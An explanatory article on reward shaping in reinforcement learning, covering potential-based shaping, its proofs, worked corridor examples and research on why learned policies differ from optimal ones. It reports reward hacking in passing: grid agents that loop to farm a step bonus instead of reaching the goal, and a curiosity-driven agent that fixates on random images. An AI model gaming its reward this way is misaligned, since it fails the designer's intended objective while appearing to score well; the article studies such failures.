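# Reward shaping and the interpretability and predictability of learned policies

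## What is reward shaping, and what can it make easier to understand?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to a task's existing ones, usually for visible progress, so that the agent finds good behaviour sooner. In *Reward Shaping*, an encyclopedia entry, Wiewiora (2017) describes rewards for progress towards a good solution as a supplement to the problem's "natural" reward, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem.

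A person writes these extra rewards, or at least chooses the rule that generates them, so they seem like a convenient way to make an agent easier to understand. How well this works depends on what one wants to understand, because a readable reward may still produce unexpected behaviour, and observers may be able to predict what an agent will do without being able to tell what reward it learned from.

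### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces the task to three signals between the agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. At each time step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. One step later it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

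A policy π is the agent's rule of conduct. It assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action a in each state s. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. If the task ends, as a game does, the sum of discounted rewards stops there. One run from start to end is called an episode.

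Two kinds of value summarise what a policy can expect. The state value is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. Its values are written V∗ and Q∗. Anyone who knows Q∗ can act optimally by choosing an action with the highest Q∗ in each state.

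Shaping changes the rewards that enter these sums. In the general form that Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, write down, the agent trains on

R′ = R + F

where R is the base reward, the reward function before any shaping, F is the shaping reward, and their sum R′ is the shaped reward. F(s, a, s′) may depend on the old state, the action and the new state. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, reserve "reward shaping" for changes that leave the optimal policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of F with that property, potential-based shaping, which pays the agent for differences in a number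 attached to each state. The wider usage is more practical, because designers have also added plenty of rewards that do change the optimal policy.

The fourth thing is the intended objective, which is what the designer actually wants done. It appears in no formula, and the base reward R may express it badly. For example, Sutton and Barto would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Their rule is that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

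The rule's distinction between "what" and "how" can be hard to apply. In an example earlier in the same chapter, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty belongs to the base reward if the designer wants smooth motion for its own sake, but it is shaping if smoothness is only a hint about how to place objects faster. The program would be the same in both cases, so only the designer could say whether the penalty was shaping.

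### A corridor with one exit

A small task illustrates these definitions. A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right, and an exit beyond cell 3. The agent can move left or right. A wall closes the left end, so an agent that moves left in cell 0 stays there. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

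We can calculate the optimal values by working backwards from the exit. Moving right from cell 3 earns 10 immediately, so V∗(3) = 10. From cell 2, the same 10 arrives one step later, so V∗(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another step back gives V∗(1) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and another gives V∗(0) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Moving left earns no immediate reward, so it is worth 0.9 times the value of the cell where the agent lands.

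| Cell | V∗ | Q∗ for moving right | Q∗ for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.561 |
| 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 6.561 |

Moving right has the higher value in every cell, so the optimal policy is to move right until the agent exits. One wrong move reduces the return only slightly, because the agent can still turn around and collect the reward of 10 slightly later.

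### Why designers add rewards

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero in all but a few states or transitions. An untrained agent has to reach the exit by chance before it can learn anything. If it moves left or right at random from cell 0, it needs 20 moves on average to get out. In a corridor of 100 cells, the average is 10,100 moves, and the agent earns no reward until the last one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that shaping helps more when the agent is more likely to waste time in parts of the environment that lead nowhere. A small reward for each step towards the exit would give the agent feedback from its first move.

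The idea and the term "shaping" came from animal training. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner first tried the method in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. The term appeared in print in 1951. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead trace the idea to a rat that learned to push a lever because Skinner rewarded any movement towards it. Peterson points out that in the lever experiments Skinner published in 1938, the apparatus delivered the food without a trainer judging the animal's progress, and that Skinner conceded some forty years later that he had never shaped lever pressing by hand.

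Peterson also recounts how Skinner trained a Dalmatian in 1952 to "run up the wall" within twenty minutes. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall, rewarded the dog for raising its head to one stripe, and then rewarded it only for reaching the next stripe up. In this kind of shaping, the trainer stops rewarding a step once the animal has mastered it. In its basic form, the shaping reward F instead stays the same for a given transition throughout training, so an agent can keep collecting it long after the hint has stopped being useful.

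Robot researchers took up the method in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, trained simulated and real robots to perform predefined behaviours, and got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) followed animal experiments more closely, using a model of successive approximation that let one mobile robot learn several tasks from the same inborn behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance and steer to a goal at the same time.

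### The policy that training produces

The task's reward, environment and discount factor determine the optimal policy, whether or not anyone trains an agent. The learned policy is the one that a particular training run produces, and it can differ a good deal from the optimal policy, even in the corridor.

Many algorithms keep an estimate of Q for every state and action and correct it after each move:

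Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the agent's next action and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose that all eight estimates in the corridor start at zero and that α = 0.1. During the first episode, the agent wanders without reward, so its estimates stay at zero until it leaves through the exit. The estimate for moving right in cell 3 then rises from 0 to 1, while the other seven stay at zero. If training stopped here, the learned policy would be correct in cell 3 and arbitrary in the other three cells.

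The information spreads back towards cell 0 over further episodes. With enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the learned policy approaches the optimal one, but a real run has to stop at some point. The policy it has learned by then depends on the algorithm, its settings and chance in early exploration, which is why Harutyunyan and colleagues report averages over 50 independent runs. So a proof about optimal policies doesn't necessarily apply to the agent that training produces.

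### Reward, decision and behaviour

Understanding an agent can mean understanding its reward function, the reasons for a particular decision, or its behaviour over time. Understanding one of these may not be enough to understand the others.

The corridor's reward function fits on one line, giving 10 for leaving and nothing otherwise. Readability here means how easy the reward's text or code is to understand, and shaping can reduce it. Ibrahim and colleagues list complexity among the pitfalls of reward design because a function with many factors is hard to interpret and to design.

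We can explain a single decision by comparing the returns the agent expects from each move. In cell 1, the agent moves right because it estimates a return of 8.1 for that move and 6.561 for the other. This explanation is limited because each estimate combines all the predicted future rewards into one number, and a person who sees only that number can't tell which rewards it includes. That hardly matters here, where the only reward is at the single exit, but it would matter with a dozen rewards.

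Predictability concerns what the agent will do, and it depends on who is predicting and what information they have. An engineer who has the reward function and a map of the corridor can work out the table above and forecast every move, provided that the learned policy is close to optimal. A bystander who has neither, but watches the agent go from cell 0 to cell 1 to cell 2, will guess that it is heading for something on the right. Legibility measures how quickly such an observer can infer the goal. A third person may have only an explanation, such as "it goes right because the exit is there". That is enough to forecast what the agent will do from cell 2, but it may mislead if somebody moves the exit to the left end after training, because an agent that only stores one estimate per cell will keep walking right.

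Predicting an agent's behavior well does not require knowing its reward either. If the corridor's reward is changed to −1 for every move until the agent is out, as Sutton and Barto describe for mazes, the optimal policy is still to go right in every cell. Someone who has watched a hundred runs could predict the next one perfectly without knowing which of the two rewards the agent trained on.

An experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues shows the opposite case, in which a simple reward produced surprising behaviour. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and earns a reward for reaching the bottom right corner. As a hint, they added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. This reward is easy to understand, and most readers would expect the agent to walk to the far corner. But the agents got worse as they trained, because they found a cycle of moves that let them collect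 the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward it is given but fails at the intended objective.

With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternates right and left forever collects bonuses worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. The direct walk collects a little over 30 in bonuses, plus the discounted goal reward. Unless that reward is large enough to make up the difference, alternating is the better policy under the shaped reward, and the agent's action values explain each move.

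The same researchers tried a similar bonus on a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced, rewarding the agent for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. This bonus is just as easy to understand, but it did much less harm because the goal of the task is to keep going for as long as possible. Someone who saw only the two reward functions, without the environments, could not have told which agent would learn the wrong behaviour.

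## When does shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

The bonus in the grid experiment backfired because it rewarded the agent for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. The same problem arises in the corridor if every move right earns an extra 3. An agent in cell 3 then gets 13 for leaving. If it instead moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever, it gets 3 on every second move, which is worth 2.7/(1 − 0.9²), or about 14.2, so leaving is no longer optimal.

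Ng and colleagues closed this loophole with a shaping reward built from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward for each move is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. If the potential Φ rises towards the goal, the shaping reward is usually positive for steps forward and negative for steps back.

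### Why the shaping rewards cancel

By the theorem, if F has this form, the shaped reward R + F and the base reward R have the same optimal policies. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any Φ, even a misleading one, provided that Φ is zero wherever an episode ends.

To prove it, suppose that the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

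[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After N moves the sum has collapsed, or "telescoped", to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, γᴺ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. If the task ends at s_N, the first term is zero because Φ(s_N) is zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent is in s₀ before it chooses its first action, so no policy can affect this term.

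Every path from a state s therefore scores exactly Φ(s) less under the shaped reward than under the base reward. The same is true of averages over paths, so for every policy π

Q^π under R + F = Q^π under R, minus Φ(s)

In any one state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best by the same margin.

The original proof reaches the same result in a different way. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of an action as its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Ng and colleagues subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange the terms to get the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. They also point out that the shift is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. For example, a policy that falls 1 short of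 the best possible return under R also falls exactly 1 short under R + F.

### The corridor with a potential

Let Φ be three times the cell number, from 0 in cell 0 to 9 in cell 3, and 0 at the exit. The table shows the shaped reward for each move and the resulting optimal action values.

| Cell | Φ | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left | Q∗ right | Q∗ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | −3.6 | 1 | −0.9 |
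| 2 | 6 | 2.1 | −3.3 | 3 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | −3 | 5.1 | 3.561 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 7.29 | 6.561 |

Leaving from cell 3 scored 10 before shaping. Now it scores 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 1, because the agent loses the cell's potential of 9. Shuttling forever between cells 3 and 2 used to score 0. Now each round trip adds −3.6 for the move left and 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.89 for the move right, a total of −1.71, and the discounted sum over all round trips is −1.71/(1 − 0.81) = −9. Both scores have dropped by 9, so the gap between them is still 10.

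In every cell, the immediate reward is now higher for going right than for going left, which gives the agent the early feedback it lacked. The policy is the same as before, but the action values are harder to interpret. Under the base reward they rose towards the exit, whereas under the shaped reward they fall from 7.29 in cell 0 to 1 in cell 3. Someone who took a high value to mean "close to the goal" would place the exit at the wrong end of the corridor.

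Ng and colleagues suggest choosing a potential close to V∗, the optimal state value. With Φ = V∗ in the corridor, every move right earns 0 and every move left earns a negative reward, so the agent could find the optimal policy by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew V∗ wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice Φ has to be an estimate. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and goes in a random direction otherwise. Each step earns a reward of −1. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential. For a harder grid, where the agent has to pick up flags in a fixed order, they based the potential on the number of flags it had collected.

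### What it means that the form is necessary

The theorem also has a converse. If F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward, adding F makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. Ng and colleagues say this holds "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this condition as having no knowledge of how actions change the state.

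A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for every move right does no harm, because leaving from cell 3 scores 10.1 and endless shuttling scores less than 0.5. Yet no potential can produce this bonus. Moving into the wall earns no bonus and leaves the agent in cell 0, so Φ(0) must be 0. Moving from cell 1 to cell 0 also earns no bonus, so Φ(1) must be 0 too. But then moving from cell 0 to cell 1 would have to earn 0 instead of 0.1.

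The bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged only because the exit reward is so large. If leaving earned 0.3 instead of 10, the agent would score 0.4 for leaving and about 0.47 for shuttling. A designer who knows the size of the reward and the layout of the corridor can check whether the bonus changes the optimal policy. In reinforcement learning, designers usually can't make this check, and the potential-based form is meant for that case.

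### Where an episode ends

The proof requires Φ to be zero at the end of an episode, a condition that is easy to overlook in a program. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that otherwise the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the return. This term depends on where the episode ends, which the agent's actions influence, so it can change which policy is optimal.

Suppose a cell has two exits, each one move away, with rewards of 10 and 5. The designer assigns a potential of 10 to the poorer exit and 0 to the better one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the poorer exit scores 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and the better one scores 10, before subtracting the cell's own potential, which lowers both scores equally. The optimal policy now takes the poorer exit, even though F has the form the theorem requires.

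This gap between theorem and program arises because programs normally end the episode as soon as the agent reaches the exit. In the mathematical model, the agent can stay in that final state forever, receiving a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −10, enough to cancel the potential the agent received on entering. Ending the episode at the exit omits these negative rewards, so the potential is never cancelled. Setting Φ to zero at the exit fixes this by leaving no potential to cancel.

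Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the final move, but later found that this only moves the problem one step earlier. If a separate cell leads to each exit, and the cell before the poorer exit has a potential of 10, the agent keeps that potential when it leaves and again prefers the poorer exit.

Time limits need the same care, because a run that stops after a fixed number of steps can end in any state. Grześ requires the potential to be zero for whichever state a run stops in, but the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. The effect of a mistake depends on the discount factor. If the corridor runs stopped after 20 moves, the leftover term could be at most 0.9²⁰ × 9, or about 1.1, compared with 9 without discounting.

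The condition also explains why adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy. If every move in the corridor earns an extra 2, staying inside forever gives a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while leaving from cell 3 gives 12. A potential of −20 in every cell would also add 2 to the reward for each move inside the corridor, but with Φ = 0 at the exit, it would add 20 for the last move. Leaving would then give 30 and staying 20, which restores the original gap of 10.

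In tasks with several agents, shaping should preserve the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Grześ reports that other researchers proved that potential-based shaping does this, but shows that the result can fail when a final state has a nonzero potential. In his example, two agents play a two-move game with endings worth 10, 9 and −10. No equilibrium leads to the ending worth −10, but a large enough potential on that ending could create one.

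### Advice about actions and potentials that change

A potential on states can express "cell 3 is a good place to be", but it can't express "push right when you are in cell 3". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. To keep the optimal policy unchanged, the agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its action values before comparing them. Suppose the designer gives moving right in cell 3 a potential of 5 and everything else 0. The shaped value of moving right there is 10 − 5 = 5, and the value of moving left is still 8.1. An agent that picked the higher value would go left, against the advice. Adding the 5 back raises the value of moving right to 10, so the agent makes the right choice.

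Devlin and Kudenko (2012) allowed the potential to change while the agent learns. Their form, as Harutyunyan and colleagues give it, is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The cancellation works only if the agent gives up the same number on leaving a state that it received on entering. For example, an agent that enters cell 3 when its potential is 9 receives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the potential then drops to 0 and the program uses the new number when the agent leaves, the agent keeps the 8.1. The program has to remember the old number for one more step.

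This matters more now that many systems revise their shaping rewards during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods and asks which guarantees still hold in modern systems, for instance when the learner reuses stored experience or rescales its rewards. Bahrpeyma treats the relationship between the speed of shaping changes and the learner's stability as an open problem.

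### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice can be hard to express as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If she gives the action a potential of 1 in both states and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for moving from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

Their solution was to let the expert write any bonus B(s, a) and have the program find a matching potential. The program learns Φ as a second set of action values, alongside the agent's own, using −B as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

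Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero, because there is then no leftover term to add back. The converted bonus made the agent learn faster on the grid where the plain bonus had trapped it.

The claim is false. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) identifies the flaw in the proof. The potential is zero at the start of training but changes afterwards, so for a decision at a later time t, the leftover term is −Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the action. A simpler reason to doubt the claim is that if the shaping reward settles to B on average, the agent ends up training on R + B, which amounts to adding the plain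 bonus that the method was meant to make safe.

Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the finding that good advice speeds up learning, on both the grid and the pole-balancing task. They note that the original experiments had not tested whether advice could lead the agent to a worse policy, and their own tests confirmed that it could. They then derived a correction that restores policy invariance, but good advice no longer sped up learning when they applied it.

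Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, doesn't change the agent's value estimates but pushes its choice of actions towards the advice. The push is strongest early in training and fades to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. Leaving the optimal policy unchanged requires the push to reach zero, so an agent whose training stops earlier still partly follows the advice.

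### Rewards for curiosity

Many systems use intrinsic motivation, which means extra rewards based on the agent's experience, such as a reward for visiting states it has rarely seen. These rewards depend on the whole history of training, so no fixed potential on states can represent them. They can also distract the agent. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing unpredictable things and kept watching a screen of random images.

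They start from a general condition. For an episode of N steps and a potential Φₜ that may depend on anything, shaping preserves the optimal policies if the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

does not depend on the action the agent takes at time t. Ng and colleagues meet this condition by keeping actions out of Φ, and Grześ by setting Φ_N to zero. Forbes and colleagues noticed that both terms can depend on the action as long as the dependence cancels in the difference.

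Their basic method uses this freedom to give the intrinsic rewards as usual and subtract them all on the last move. Suppose an agent earns an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of the first two moves of a three-move episode, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the last move, the method subtracts 1/0.9² + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 1.9, the same as the two rewards together. Halfway through an episode, the agent can still earn more intrinsic rewards, but these will be subtracted too. It can't change the amount that will be subtracted for rewards it has already earned, so its best action is the one that is best under the base reward.

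This works only if an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's past and present actions and not on its future ones. Rewards for novelty or surprise usually satisfy the condition. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards the agent for reaching states from which its later actions could have a large effect.

Long episodes make the final deduction very large, because the amount subtracted for each intrinsic reward grows by a factor of 1/γ with every move. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the first of 100 moves becomes a deduction of about 34,000 on the last. Forbes and colleagues warn that an agent may at first learn that places near the end of an episode are bad, and have to unlearn this later. One remedy is to subtract the average intrinsic reward from each intrinsic reward, so that the final deduction is zero on average. They also generalise the method so that the designer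 can choose when to subtract each reward, provided that it is subtracted exactly once and never before the agent receives it. In two small test environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, these methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

### Other changes that preserve optimal policies

Potential-based shaping is only one way to change a reward without changing the optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued such changes and worked out what each leaves intact. They were studying reward learning, in which a program tries to infer a reward function from behaviour or from people's judgements. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, the program cannot tell them apart, however much data it has.

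| Change to the reward | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ zero in terminal states | Optimal policies and the gaps between action values |
| Shift reward between possible next states, keeping the expected reward of each action | All action values |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Optimal policies, while the gaps between action values change |
| Change rewards on transitions the agent can never reach | All behaviour from the starting states |
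| Make any change that keeps the same actions optimal under the known transition probabilities | Optimal policies |

Shifting reward between next states matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. If a move right from cell 3 reached the exit only 80% of the time, a reward of 10 for reaching the exit would have the same expected value as a reward of 8 for attempting the move, whether or not it succeeds. The action values would therefore be identical.

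The last row of the table covers every change that preserves the full set of optimal policies in a particular task. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for it. A new reward R₂ passes if there is some function Ψ on states for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Here Ψ plays the part of the new optimal state value.

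In the corridor, a reward of 0 for each move right and −1 for each move left passes the test with Ψ = 0 everywhere. It has the same optimal policy as the base reward, even though it doesn't depend on where the exit is. If the exit moved to the left end, this reward would be wrong, but the base reward of 10 for leaving would still describe the task, with or without potential-based shaping. The potential-based form covers fewer changes to the reward because its guarantee has to hold for every possible layout.

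The catalogue is also relevant to agents that sometimes choose badly. A common model of such agents, the Boltzmann-rational policy, picks better actions more often, with odds that depend on the gap between the actions' values. In cell 3 of the corridor, the gap between right and left is 1.9. With the model's precision parameter set to 1, the agent moves right about 87% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to about 98%, while potential-based shaping leaves it at 87%. To predict such an agent's mistakes, an observer needs to know the scale of its rewards but not any potential the designer added.

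Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare whole runs by their returns, with some random error, even unlimited comparisons also can't reveal a potential that has the same value in every starting state. Such a potential can't be detected because it changes every run's return by the same amount.

### What the theorem does not promise

Policy invariance means that potential-based shaping adds no new faults to the optimal policy, but shaping also can't correct a base reward R that fails to express the intended objective. Suppose the designer of the corridor had written the bonus of 3 for every move right into R itself. Shuttling from cell 3 would then beat leaving by about 1.2, and any potential would preserve that gap. The same is true of the chess program that earns rewards for capturing pieces.

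The theorem also does not cover learned policies. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on an agent's updates as changing its initial estimates of the action values. These estimates can affect which actions the agent tries first and what it has learned by the end of training. Even when training succeeds, a task may have several optimal policies. Shaping keeps them all optimal but may change which one the agent learns.

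## Why can the learned policy change when the optimal policy does not?

Wiewiora's proof compares two Q-learning agents. Q-learning follows the update rule given earlier, except that it uses the highest estimate in the next state instead of the estimate for the agent's next action. One agent receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at zero. The other receives only the base reward, but its estimates in each state s start at Φ(s). If both agents go through the same moves, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

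Take the corridor with Φ equal to three times the cell number and a learning rate of 0.1. When each agent first moves right from cell 1 to cell 2, its estimate for that move becomes

shaped agent: 0 + 0.1 × [2.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.24

unshaped agent: 3 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3] = 3.24

Both estimates rise by 0.24. The shaped agent gets the 2.4 as a reward, while the unshaped agent gets it from the difference between its starting estimates for the two cells. Every later update also changes both agents' estimates by the same amount, so their estimates for cell 1 always differ by exactly 3.

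The agents also behave identically if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between estimates within a state. Wiewiora points out that nearly all common rules do. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate, the ε-greedy rule adds an occasional random move, and the Boltzmann rule sets the odds from the gaps between estimates. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their estimates would break the equivalence. With that rule, after the update above, the shaped agent would always go right from cell 1 (0.24 against 0), but the unshaped agent would go right 52% of the time (3.24 against 3).

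A potential acts as a set of initial value estimates, which experience gradually corrects. While those estimates still matter, they affect where the agent explores and which actions it repeats. All actions in a state start with the same estimate, so the potential doesn't favour any of them until the agent has tried one.

### How training can end differently

With enough exploration and training, these initial guesses stop affecting the policy of an agent that stores its estimates in a table, but real training usually falls short of that.

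The simplest case is when training stops early. In the earlier example, one episode in the unshaped corridor taught the agent only to go right in cell 3. With the potential above, a greedy agent that breaks ties at random prefers to go right in all four cells after one episode. A poor potential can instead slow learning arbitrarily, even though the invariance theorem still holds (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026).

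Limited exploration can make the difference permanent. Suppose the potential is −2 in every cell and 0 at the exit. Every move that stays inside the corridor now earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. If a greedy agent bumps into the wall first, its estimate for that move rises to 0.02, while its estimate for going right stays at zero. It therefore keeps bumping into the wall, and its estimate for that move climbs towards 2. It never tries going right, which is worth 9.29 under the shaped reward. Occasional random moves would eventually make it try going right, but training might end first. Wiewiora warns that when estimates start below their optimal values, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions.

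Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for such networks. With shaping, a network that estimates state values has to learn V − Φ instead of V, which may be easier or harder to represent.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* with agents that saw only a small square of a 9 × 9 grid. The agents had to find the one gap in a line of lava and reach a goal behind it. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the length of the shortest open path. With ten runs per condition, the path potential sped up learning. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

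These deaths are a side effect of the rule that Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, also raised the potential to 0. Halfway along, the straight-line potential gave a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards cancel, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this. On a similar map with a wall instead of lava, some agents with the path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

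Even when training succeeds, there may be several optimal policies the agent could learn. For example, suppose an agent starts at the top left of a 2 × 2 grid and earns 10 for reaching the bottom right. Going right and then down is as good as going down and then right. If the top right square has a potential of 5 and the others have 0, moving right first earns 4.5 and moving down first earns nothing. A greedy agent that has tried both will settle on going right. Moving the potential to the bottom left square would make it settle on going down.

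### The scale and offset of the potential

The agent stuck at the wall shows that adding a constant to the potential can affect learning, even though it leaves the order of the states unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update for a move that doesn't end the episode raises its estimate only if

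R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

Ideally, moves to a higher potential would pass this test and all others would fail. With Q₀ = 0, a move passes if its shaped reward is positive. In the example with a potential of −2, every move inside the corridor passed, including bumping into the wall.

Even the optimal state value V∗, which Ng and colleagues recommended as a potential, can fail if the initial Q-values, Q₀, don't suit it. When Müller and Kudenko used V∗ on a 25 × 25 grid, agents whose Q-values started at 0 quickly found short routes, but those that started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

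Making the potential larger doesn't solve this problem, because the agent loses its current potential when it reaches the goal. If we double the corridor's potential, moving from cell 3 to the goal earns 10 − 18 = −8, while going back to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 12 − 18 = −7.2. An agent that has tried each move once will prefer to go back. For the first updates to encourage reaching the goal and discourage other endings, the potentials can span no more than the difference between the goal reward and the reward for an ordinary move.

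Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every nonterminal state adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the base reward for an ordinary move. This makes the test depend only on the original potential. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched their starting estimates.

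The shift also changes the reward for the last move. In a version of the grid where every move had a reward of −1, the matching shift added a bonus of about 20 for ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. Some agents learned the task very quickly, while others never learned it and kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. These agents differed only in the random events of training.

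Shifts also affected agents with neural networks. In the pole-balancing task, where each step earns 1, shifts with b at or below zero helped, but agents performed close to zero when b was positive. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step earns -1, agents learned the best policies with b = 1.

### How much exploration a good hint can save

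In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn. The designer gives their algorithm a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal state value V∗ and a factor β such that V∗ never exceeds βṼ. The algorithm gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, scales this bonus by Ṽ, and caps its own estimate of a state's value at βṼ. It does not add a potential-based reward.

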